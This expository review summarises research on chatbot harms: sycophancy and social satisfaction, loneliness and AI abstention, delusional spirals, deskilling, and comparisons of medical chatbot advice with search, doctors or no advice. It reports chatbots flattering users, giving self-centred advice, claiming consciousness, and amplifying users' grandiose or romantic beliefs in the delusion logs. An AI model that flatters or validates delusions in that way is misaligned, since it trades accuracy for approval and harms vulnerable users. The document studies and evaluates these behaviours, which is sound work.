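Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested whether it changes how people see their friends and families. They recruited 1,400 US adults and analysed data from 1,364. Participants were randomly assigned to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics involving doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do damage.

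People in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They still preferred taking personal problems to friends and family over asking the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group.

Both effects had a Cohen's d of about 0.2, meaning the groups differed by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 58% of the sycophantic group would fall below the neutral group's average satisfaction, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. No participant could have detected a difference this small in her own life.

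The shift in advice-seeking is the firmer of the two results because it was a main outcome of the study, while satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Participants' friends had presumably not changed, but people in the sycophantic group felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for much of the drop in satisfaction. The shifting standard also appeared in a separate study, in which 592 people had one conversation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one expected to need more effort afterwards to make a chosen friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18).

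Several feared effects did not appear. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, felt no less understood by them and showed no loss of intellectual humility. Participants felt better after conversations with the sycophantic chatbot than after those with the other two, but emotional well-being did not differ between the three groups.

Participants said they were more likely to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice, and a UK trial found that people readily follow a chatbot's personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues also report that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-centred than that of the other chatbots. Telling users to choose a less flattering style might not help much. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to,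 but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Heavy use, loneliness and stopping

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI that asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

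People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, meaning they felt they needed it and were distressed when separated from it. The regression coefficient was largest for dependence (0.10) and smaller for loneliness (0.03). But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and lonely people may choose to talk longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for initial loneliness, which helps but cannot account for events during the study, such as a breakup, that could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot.

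The comparisons between versions are better evidence because people were randomly assigned to a version. At the same daily usage, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but these differences faded with heavy use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones did. Adjusting for usage is a problem here too, because the voices led people to talk longer (about 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text).

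The trial had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both. They first measured dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so the results leave out any change during that week.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of conversation topics.

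Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person and reported more social support, with no significant change in time spent working. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly at either point.

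In written comments, 7.7% of the two-week group described turning to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI. Another 42.3% noticed little or no change in their social lives. The average effect may come from a minority of participants, or from changes too small for most people to notice.

The longest of these studies followed users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users and then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively someone used the chatbots in the first survey had no direct association with well-being in the second. Zhang and colleagues did find an indirect one, in two steps. People who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower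 well-being:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use would thus have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, a tiny difference. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey. The calculation would give the same result if people turned to chatbots because they had few friends.

### Where the studies disagree

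The table gives the direction of each main result. "Contact" means time spent with other people or the number of meetings with them.

| Study | What it compared | Loneliness or social satisfaction | Contact | Mood or general well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Heavier and lighter users | Heavier users lonelier | Heavier users had less | Not a main outcome |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic and neutral chatbots | Sycophantic group less satisfied | No difference | Better mood after conversations, no difference in well-being |
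| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks and one day without AI | Two-week group less lonely | Two-week group had more | No difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | More and less engaged users | Part of the well-being score | More engaged users had less | Lower, but only indirectly |

The studies conflict most clearly on contact with other people, perhaps because they compared different things. One study compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots, which took up about the same amount of a participant's time, so any meetings they displaced would not show up as a difference between the groups. Another removed every AI assistant for two weeks, including the quick answers that save someone from asking a colleague. If this explanation is right, flattery changes how people feel about their friends, while ordinary use changes how often they see them.

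Findings on the amount of use also conflict. Fang and colleagues linked longer daily use to more loneliness, but in the abstention experiment heavy daily users gained no more from stopping than light users did. People with older ChatGPT accounts gained more. Habits built over years may matter more than daily minutes, though people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

### Who took part and who dropped out

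All of these studies lost or excluded people, with different consequences. In the abstention experiment, 14% of the two-week group did not complete the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, probably because full compliance earned $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. If the people who left the one-day group had become much less lonely, their absence would make abstention look better than it was.

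A rough calculation shows how much less lonely they would have to be. With 26% of the group missing, the missing people's loneliness would need to have fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed to cancel an effect of 0.10:

0.26 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10

That is a large difference, so dropout alone probably does not explain the result, and a reweighted analysis gave similar estimates. But a difference half as large would still halve the effect. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. They also knew what the researchers had asked them to do, so some may have made an effort to see friends.

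The sycophancy trial lost 15.7% of the people with chatbots and 10% of those without, but dropout did not differ significantly across the conditions, so it is less of a concern. In the four-week trial, people talked to the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, so the trial's evidence on heavy use comes from a few people who chose to use the chatbot heavily.

Dropout is most serious in the Character.AI study, where 63% of the first sample did not return. Most of them had left the site through which the researchers recruited them. But heavier chatbot users and people with higher well-being were also less likely to return, so the second survey under-represents both groups. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured, and acknowledge that they could not correct for the rest. They also required participants to have used the service for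 over a month, which left out people who tried it and quickly gave up.

The first three studies in the table lasted only two to four weeks, and two of them used versions of GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced. They give reasonable evidence of small effects, but none can show whether a difference of 0.2 standard deviations grows, levels off or disappears over several years.

### Chat logs of people who reported delusions

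Averages are a poor guide to how one person comes to serious harm. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose relatives had reported it. All the logs showed signs of delusion, a belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read in full, so the researchers had a language model label each message for 28 features, such as a chatbot's claim to be conscious. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels agreed moderately well with people's labels (kappa 0.57), about as well as people's labels agreed with each other (0.61).

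The chatbots commonly restated what the user had said, extended it, and told the user how important it was. About 36% of their messages summarised the user's words, and about 37% attributed great significance to the user or the conversation. A single summary is harmless, but thousands of them, combined with praise and little disagreement, may help turn a user's hunch about physics into a conviction that they have discovered faster-than-light travel.

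One participant began by having a chatbot write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A reader of the chat log might struggle to identify the message at which this belief began.

The bond between the user and the chatbot seemed to reinforce itself. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Affection may have kept people talking, but people who would have talked for hours anyway may also have become more affectionate.

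These logs are evidence of how a spiral can develop, but they cannot be used to estimate how often one does. Moore and colleagues found participants through a support group, press coverage and word of mouth, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. They had no logs from heavy users who stayed well, so they cannot tell which features are unique to people who became deluded. They also cannot tell which participants would have become deluded without a chatbot. As with complaints, the sample can include only people who recognised the harm, or whose relatives did.

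### Loss of skill

People who use AI for a task may become worse at doing it alone. Their results with AI may be as good as before or better, so the loss shows only when they work without it.

This happened when AI was introduced in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The AI marks suspicious growths on the video as the doctor watches. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using such a system for some examinations. Looking only at examinations done without AI, they compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

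The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the fall reflects lost skill, doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients per 100. These patients would go home with a clear result, and a cancer might not appear for years. They never used the AI, and their examinations did not involve it.

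The study cannot establish that the doctors lost skill, because it compared two periods without a control group of centres that never introduced AI. The patients may have been healthier in the second period, or the doctors busier. Examinations done with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% found before AI was introduced. The tool was designed to increase detection and should have raised that figure, so something other than lost skill may have lowered detection in both groups. The system was an image detector, and its effects may not carry over to chatbots.

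Experiments on learning have stronger designs but cover shorter periods. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 50% on average and the group without AI scored 67%, and the AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. How people used the assistant seemed to matter, since those who asked for explanations did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, but that comparison is weak because participants chose their own approach and each group was small.

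This experiment tested people immediately after one session, so it does not show whether the gap would last. It also measured a failure to gain a skill, not the loss of one. A doctor who loses a skill does worse than she used to, but a beginner who never acquires it has no earlier performance that could alert her, and her deficit shows only in comparison with other beginners.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice results even more and largely avoided the loss. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned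 less, and a provider looking at their correct practice answers would not have suspected a problem either.

Loss of skill also makes other harms harder to find. If years of relying on AI halved the share of errors that programmers recognise, they would report half as many, even though the number of errors had not changed.

### Reasonable reliance

People have always relied on tools and experts, often rightly. Few drivers can repair a gearbox, and not having to learn saves them time. Abstaining from AI also has drawbacks. Zhao and colleagues do not recommend it, because AI has benefits at work. In their two-week group, 8.8% of comments described worse or mixed social interactions.

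The Flourish trial provides evidence that some people benefit. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list (d = 0.33). They also improved slightly more on loneliness, belonging and resilience. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

The trial compared the app with a waiting list, so students may have responded partly to the attention or to expecting to feel better. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares in it. A beneficial effect is still plausible, because the app's chatbot suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation, and students used it on only three or four days a week. An assistant that encourages people to spend time with their friends may well affect them differently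 from one that replaces those friends.

Chatbots may also help people who are ill. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had significantly fewer symptoms after using a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list. The chatbots in their 19 logs and the one in the trial may both have offered constant, sympathetic attention, but with opposite results.

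### Separating dependence from useful reliance

The amount of use is a poor guide to whether dependence is harmful, since daily minutes did not predict who gained from stopping. Preference is also a poor guide, because most people chose the flattering chatbot. Distress when the AI is unavailable is some evidence of attachment, but a diabetic who loses her insulin pump is also distressed, so distress alone does not show that the attachment is harmful.

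Dependence is harmful when a person does worse without the AI, at something she needs or values, than she would have done had she never used it. Poor performance without the AI is not enough to show this. Someone who takes off her glasses reads badly, but no worse than if she had never worn them. The Polish doctors would meet this standard if the fall in detection was real and AI caused it. The students with the ordinary chatbot met it in their exam. Testing for harmful dependence takes a comparison group as well as a period without the AI.

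A loss that meets the test may still be worth accepting if the AI brings larger gains when it is available. Suppose a system raises a doctor's detection rate by 2 points when it is running, and using it lowers her unaided rate by 6 points. If *p* is the share of examinations in which the system is running, the average change in detection is

2*p* − 6(1 − *p*)

When the system's availability is 90%, the doctor finds adenomas in 1.2 more patients per 100. At 70%, she finds them in 0.4 fewer, and at 75% the system's benefit and her loss of skill cancel out. The hospital could justify relying on the system at 90% availability but not at 70%, although the doctor has lost the same amount of skill in both cases.

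A similar calculation for friendship would need a price for an evening with friends, and people would disagree about it. Researchers can still measure whether AI use adds to a person's contact with others or replaces it, and let the person judge the result. For beliefs, they can check whether someone knows the main evidence on the other side and would change her mind if that evidence were stronger. If a woman who distrusts her husband after 100 conversations with a chatbot passes that check, the chatbot may have helped her see something true. If she can no longer think of any innocent explanation for his behaviour, that would be a reason to look at the conversations.

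## Comparison with search engines, human advisers and no advice

Unlike the stronger studies of loneliness and lost skill, a count of wrong answers has no comparison group. The woman with the sore leg followed a chatbot's advice and waited ten days with a blood clot. Without the chatbot, she might have seen a doctor that afternoon. Or she might have read about strained muscles on a website or waited without asking anyone, in which case the chatbot did not delay her treatment.

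The counterfactual baseline is what would have happened to the same people if they had used a search engine, a human adviser or nothing. Excess harm is the difference:

excess harm = harm with the AI − harm under the baseline

It is negative when fewer people come to harm with the AI than without it.

Whether a chatbot seems helpful or harmful can depend on what it is compared with. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount with GPT-3 and with the stranger, and did not fall in the other two groups. So the chatbot helped compared with YouTube, but made no difference compared with the stranger. The experiment did not include time with friends, and the chatbot might have looked harmful in that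 comparison.

The choice of comparison also matters under the EU's AI Act, which bans some manipulative systems that lead people to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken". Tappin points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines seem to specify what "otherwise" means. It could mean using no AI, using a different version of the same AI, or getting advice from a friend.

### An example with 100,000 users

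Suppose that 100,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom, and that 2% of them come to harm after following its advice. Without the chatbot, 30% would have seen a doctor, 50% would have searched the web and 20% would have done nothing. The rates of harm for these alternatives are 1%, 3% and 5%, respectively. All these numbers are invented.

| Without the chatbot, they would have | People | Harmed without it | Harmed with it | Excess harm |
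|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen a doctor | 30,000 | 300 | 600 | +300 |
| Searched the web | 50,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | −500 |
| Done nothing | 20,000 | 1,000 | 400 | −600 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,800 | 2,000 | −800 |

Withdrawing the chatbot would raise the number of people harmed from 2,000 to 2,800, so even a perfect count of its failures would be misleading as the sole basis for that decision. The net figure can mislead too. A company could truthfully announce 800 fewer harms even though 300 more people would be harmed among those who would otherwise have seen a doctor.

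The totals do not show which of the 2,000 people harmed with the chatbot would have avoided harm without it. Among the 30,000 people who would otherwise have seen a doctor, 600 were harmed with the chatbot, and doctors would have harmed only 300. At least 300 of the 600 would therefore have avoided harm by seeing a doctor, and all 600 might have, if the doctors had made their mistakes with other patients. In the other two groups, anywhere from none to all of the people harmed might have avoided harm without the chatbot. Across all three groups, between 300 and 2,000 people would therefore have avoided harm without it.

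### What people would have done instead

What a user could do instead of asking an AI depends partly on the time of day. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua et al.) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot. Nearly one in five were about the user's own symptoms or a particular condition, and questions about personal symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night. Someone who asks about a rash at 11 a.m. could phone a doctor's surgery instead, but at 11 p.m. they can usually only search the web, go to an emergency department or wait until morning.

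The alternative to a chatbot also depends on place and money. People without insurance may not be able to afford a doctor, and in some regions doctors are scarce. In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used simulated patients to test a Chinese chatbot, on the grounds that chronic illness often goes undiagnosed in developing settings. Even a mediocre chatbot may be a large improvement for someone whose diabetes would otherwise go unnoticed.

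Logs record when people ask for advice, but not what they would have done without it. The public symptom checker Symptomate logged the time of day for 116,890 completed sessions in 2025 and, according to *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, what users said they planned to do next. Users stated these plans after receiving the advice, so the plans cannot serve as a baseline.

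The alternatives also change over time. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a rise in searches for a symptom predicts a fall in outpatient visits for it. Search engines may therefore have replaced some doctors' appointments before chatbots existed, although people may also search more when they cannot get an appointment. Tappin writes that chatbots can change the alternatives too, since the friend you would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot.

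Some people use a chatbot in addition to a doctor they would have seen anyway. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard, recommends using one just before or after an appointment, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. He discourages people from using it to judge emergencies. A patient who follows his advice still gets a doctor's examination, so the chatbot is less likely to delay care.

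### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a trial led from Oxford, compared chatbots with what people would normally use. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors had written ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. The options were self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

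Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant read up to two scenarios, imagined being the patient, chose one of the five options and named the conditions behind the choice. Naming one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct. The researchers collected 600 responses for each group.

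They also gave the scenarios straight to the models, with no person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions named per participant response (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
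| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, which implies a success rate somewhat under half. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases and did not differ significantly from the control group.

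The table shows that the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. One reason is that participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

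Participants also had trouble picking out the chatbots' correct suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

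Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

On their institute's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but not for choosing what to do, where the groups did about equally badly. That choice matters more to a patient, because someone who goes to hospital without knowing the name of their illness still gets treated. The trial was also too small to settle the question. With 600 responses per group, it could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points in either direction, and one point represents 1,000 people in the example above.

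The participants were not ill and had no reason to keep asking questions out of fear. Bean and colleagues scored the participants' decisions, so the trial measured failures rather than harm. It also had no group without advice, since the control group could search.

### Trials with newer models

The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024 and are several generations old. OpenAI made this point to the US radio network NPR and said it had since corrected some of the problems. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the models in the trial could already name a relevant condition about 95% of the time. A newer model would have to be better at getting the facts from people and at making its conclusion clear.

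Google's *SymptomAI* study tested whether a chatbot can draw out the facts by asking questions. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to a system built on Google's Gemini model. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One answered health questions and let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user or kept the conversation going for several turns. The researchers then checked whether the diagnosis each user later reported receiving from a clinician was among the system's top five suggestions. On average, the other four versions were about 28% more accurate than the user-led one.

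The researchers also had clinicians read 517 of the conversations and write their own lists. Other clinicians, who did not know who had written each list, judged the AI's lists significantly more accurate (odds ratio 2.56). The AI's lists were about as accurate as the clinicians' when the clinicians felt confident in their own, and the AI's advantage came from cases where they were unsure.

The study compared the system with doctors who read a transcript and could not ask questions, examine anyone or order tests. No group used a search engine or went without advice, so the study cannot estimate excess harm relative to either alternative. The accuracy check also relied on users who had seen a clinician and reported the result, which only 1,228 of the 13,917 did. Anyone the system reassured who then stayed home with a serious illness would be among the other 12,689.

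Two further trials address gaps in the evidence. Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a registered Chinese trial that assigns people to the DeepSeek model or a search engine. It also compares their answers with their own first guess and with doctors' decisions, so it covers all three alternatives. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes a trial by a university in Lahore that is recruiting participants to test a structured interface against an ordinary chatbot. The organisers designed the trial in response to findings that laypeople using chatbots did worse than those using conventional methods.

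### How often the alternatives go wrong

Doctors make diagnostic errors often enough to matter. For *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had two doctors read the records of each patient, taking admissions to five Swiss hospitals in random order. In 52 of 347 patients (15%), the hospital had missed a chance to make the correct diagnosis in time. The error harmed 43 of the 52, and five suffered major harm, such as death or permanent disability. The patients had a median age of 73 and were ill enough to be in hospital, so they are a poor match for people asking a chatbot about a sore throat.

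Outpatients are a closer match. Marx and colleagues cite error rates of 5% to 13% for them, and *Toward Safer Diagnoses* gives about 5% for the United States. Estimates for emergency departments are less reliable. The widely reported figure of more than 7.4 million misdiagnosed US patients comes from four small studies done outside the country, according to *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*.

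*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, is the best summary of the evidence on people with no help and on older digital tools. It compares how often laypeople, large language models and symptom checkers chose the right level of care. Symptom checkers are apps that ask a series of questions and then recommend a level of care. The table shows the average share of correct choices for three levels.

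| Correct level of care | Symptom checkers | Language models alone | Laypeople alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-urgent appointment | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

Laypeople recognised emergencies about as often as the language models did. The models' advice was rarely to stay at home, so following it would have sent many people to a doctor unnecessarily. The models were GPT-4 and others from the same period or earlier. They received the whole case in writing, which the Oxford trial showed favoured the models. Most of the studies used invented, clear-cut cases, and 17 of the 19 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect.

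Accuracy also varies widely among symptom checkers, from 11.5% for one app in one study to 90% for another. The apps did not improve much for years. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* found a median accuracy of 59.1% in 2015 and 55.8% in 2020. In 2020, the apps missed more than 40% of emergencies.

The Oxford trial gives a rough error rate for web search. About 57% of choices across all four groups were wrong, and the control group, most of whom searched the web, did not differ significantly from the others. Perhaps many of these wrong choices were only one step off on the five-step scale, but participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

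AI search tools look up web pages and then write an answer, so they are partly search engines and partly chatbots. Command R+ works this way, and the Oxford participants who used it chose the right course of action no more often than the other participants. That result is for a chatbot and doesn't measure how often the summaries that search engines now show above their links are wrong. Someone who searches in 2026 may read only such a summary, so the 2024 search baseline may already be out of date.

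People also ask friends, relatives and strangers on the internet for advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for advice on self-discipline from Reddit and had people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, compare four anonymous replies to each. These judges ranked the replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human reply, and by a wider margin when asked about long-term benefit. They judged how helpful the replies looked, and the study did not track what happened to the people who had asked.

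Tappin discusses a study in *Science* that found chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The humans were mostly Reddit users and advice columnists, and strangers are an unusual baseline for personal advice. A spouse or an old friend might take the user's side even more readily than a chatbot.

### Hidden errors in the baselines

All these rates leave out errors that nobody recognised, as do failure counts for AI. *Framing diagnostic error* notes that agreement between several clinicians can obscure a wrong diagnosis, which sometimes comes to light only in retrospect or after a complaint. If a doctor wrongly reassures a patient, the patient may recover by luck, go to another hospital or die of something that looks unrelated.

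Even in a careful review, the number of errors found depends on the reviewer. The two Swiss reviewers initially disagreed about 48 of the 347 patients, and after discussion the team classified 32 of those as errors. With a single reviewer at each hospital, the measured error rate could have been much lower than 15%.

Most doctors' errors are never thoroughly reviewed. Comparing a careful audit of chatbot answers with patients' complaints about doctors will therefore make the chatbot look worse than it is, and comparing complaints about chatbots with an audit of hospital records will have the opposite bias. A fair comparison needs the same cases, the same standard and an equally thorough search on both sides. Comparisons of human and AI code come closer to this, since researchers can run the same scanner on both.

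Selecting cases by their outcome causes a similar bias. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on real cases that had originally received the wrong level of care. The tool chose the correct level in 91% of them. This suggests it could have prevented many of those errors, but the test included none of the cases people had originally handled well, where the tool could only have matched them or done worse.

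### Is AI better than the realistic alternative?

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use chatbots. He argues that because health care is hard to afford and hard to get, people should compare a chatbot's advice with what they would otherwise have had. He told NPR that the advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than that of "your second cousin". This is plausible for newer models, but the Oxford trial gives it little support, because participants who could use whatever they liked chose the right care as often as those with a chatbot.

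After the test in which ChatGPT Health missed emergencies, John Mafi, a primary care doctor at UCLA Health, said that companies should first run a controlled trial to make sure that "the benefits outweigh the harms" (Advisory Board, 2026). Wachter and Mafi both want to compare benefits with harms, but they differ on what people should do until such trials exist because they have different alternatives in mind.

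Scale alone does not turn a benefit into a harm, though critics often point to it. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health. In the example, the chatbot prevents 800 harms per 100,000 users, so it would prevent 320,000 among 40 million similar users. Growth can reverse the benefit only if it changes who the users are. Suppose the chatbot becomes so convenient that 80,000 people who would otherwise have seen a doctor join the original 100,000 users. The chatbot harms 1,600 of the new users and doctors would have harmed 800, so the 800 extra harms cancel the original benefit.

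Correlated errors are a different kind of problem. Suppose 10,000 people ask whether two medicines are safe together, and 100 pharmacists each answer 100 of them. If each pharmacist has an independent 2% chance of being wrong about this pair, on average about two will be wrong, misleading about 200 people. The chance that ten or more are wrong, misleading at least 1,000 people, is below one in 10,000. If everyone instead asks the same chatbot, which also has a 2% chance of being wrong about the pair and always gives the same answer, the average number misled is still 200, but there is a 98% chance that nobody is misled and a 2% chance that all 10,000 are.

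Correlated errors make disasters more likely and second opinions less useful, though they do not change average excess harm. A patient who asks another pharmacist will probably get the right answer, while one who asks the same chatbot again will get the same wrong one. But the chatbot's provider can correct the error for everyone at once if anyone discovers it.

Real chatbots give less uniform advice than this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated users, the ten attempts to choose the right care were either all correct or all wrong in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. Real participants varied much more, because they described the same illness in different ways. Their different wording probably reduces the correlation somewhat, but it also makes the advice unpredictable.

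The objection that chatbots displace professional care is the strongest of the three, because it concerns the people who are worse off in the example. It is also the hardest to test. The Oxford control group mostly searched online, and the clinicians in the Google study only read transcripts. Neither trial compared people who relied on a chatbot with similar people who saw a doctor in person.

If displacement causes most of the excess harm, that harm can be reduced without withdrawing the chatbot. In the example, a chatbot that persuaded everyone who could see a doctor to do so would reduce the number harmed from 2,000 to 1,700, while the other 70,000 users would still rely on its advice. To do this, it would have to ask users whether they can see a doctor and how soon.

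## Follow-up studies that can find delayed harm

The Oxford researchers scored people's choices the same day, so they could not observe what would have happened to a real patient a week later. To find delayed harm, researchers have to follow up with users or link their conversations to later records from hospitals, courts or other people.

Before harm can occur and be recorded, the AI system has to make an error and somebody has to act on it. No single study design measures every step.

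| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting users again | Users and their conversations | Their account of what they did and how they are | Acting on advice, and harm that users can describe |
| Diaries | Dated entries by users | The order of question, answer and decision | Acting on advice, and attribution |
| Expert review | A random sample of conversations | An error rate | Failures |
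| Record linkage | Conversations and, for example, hospital records | An excess of illness after certain answers | Harm, and attribution for a group |
| Trigger tools | A random sample of records and a database of reports | The share of harms that the database holds | Recognition, attribution and reporting combined |
| Randomised access | Groups with and without the system | A difference in harm | Excess harm |
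| Planted errors | Tasks that contain known errors | The share that users notice | Recognition at the moment of use |

### Contacting users again

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran in July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to nine groups and had each person talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with health, work or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers repeated questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and physical symptoms, and asked everyone whether they had followed the chatbot's advice. About 95% of the participants returned for this follow-up.

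Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. People were no more cautious when the stakes were higher. More than 60% followed even the advice that an automatic grader rated as having the most serious consequences.

People who had discussed problems felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. By then, between 6% and 8% of each group had become clearly more depressed or anxious. Without the hobby group, the researchers might have blamed the advice for all of these cases. Asking people whether the advice had helped would also have misled the researchers. People who followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who did not, and the gap was just as large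 in the hobby group.

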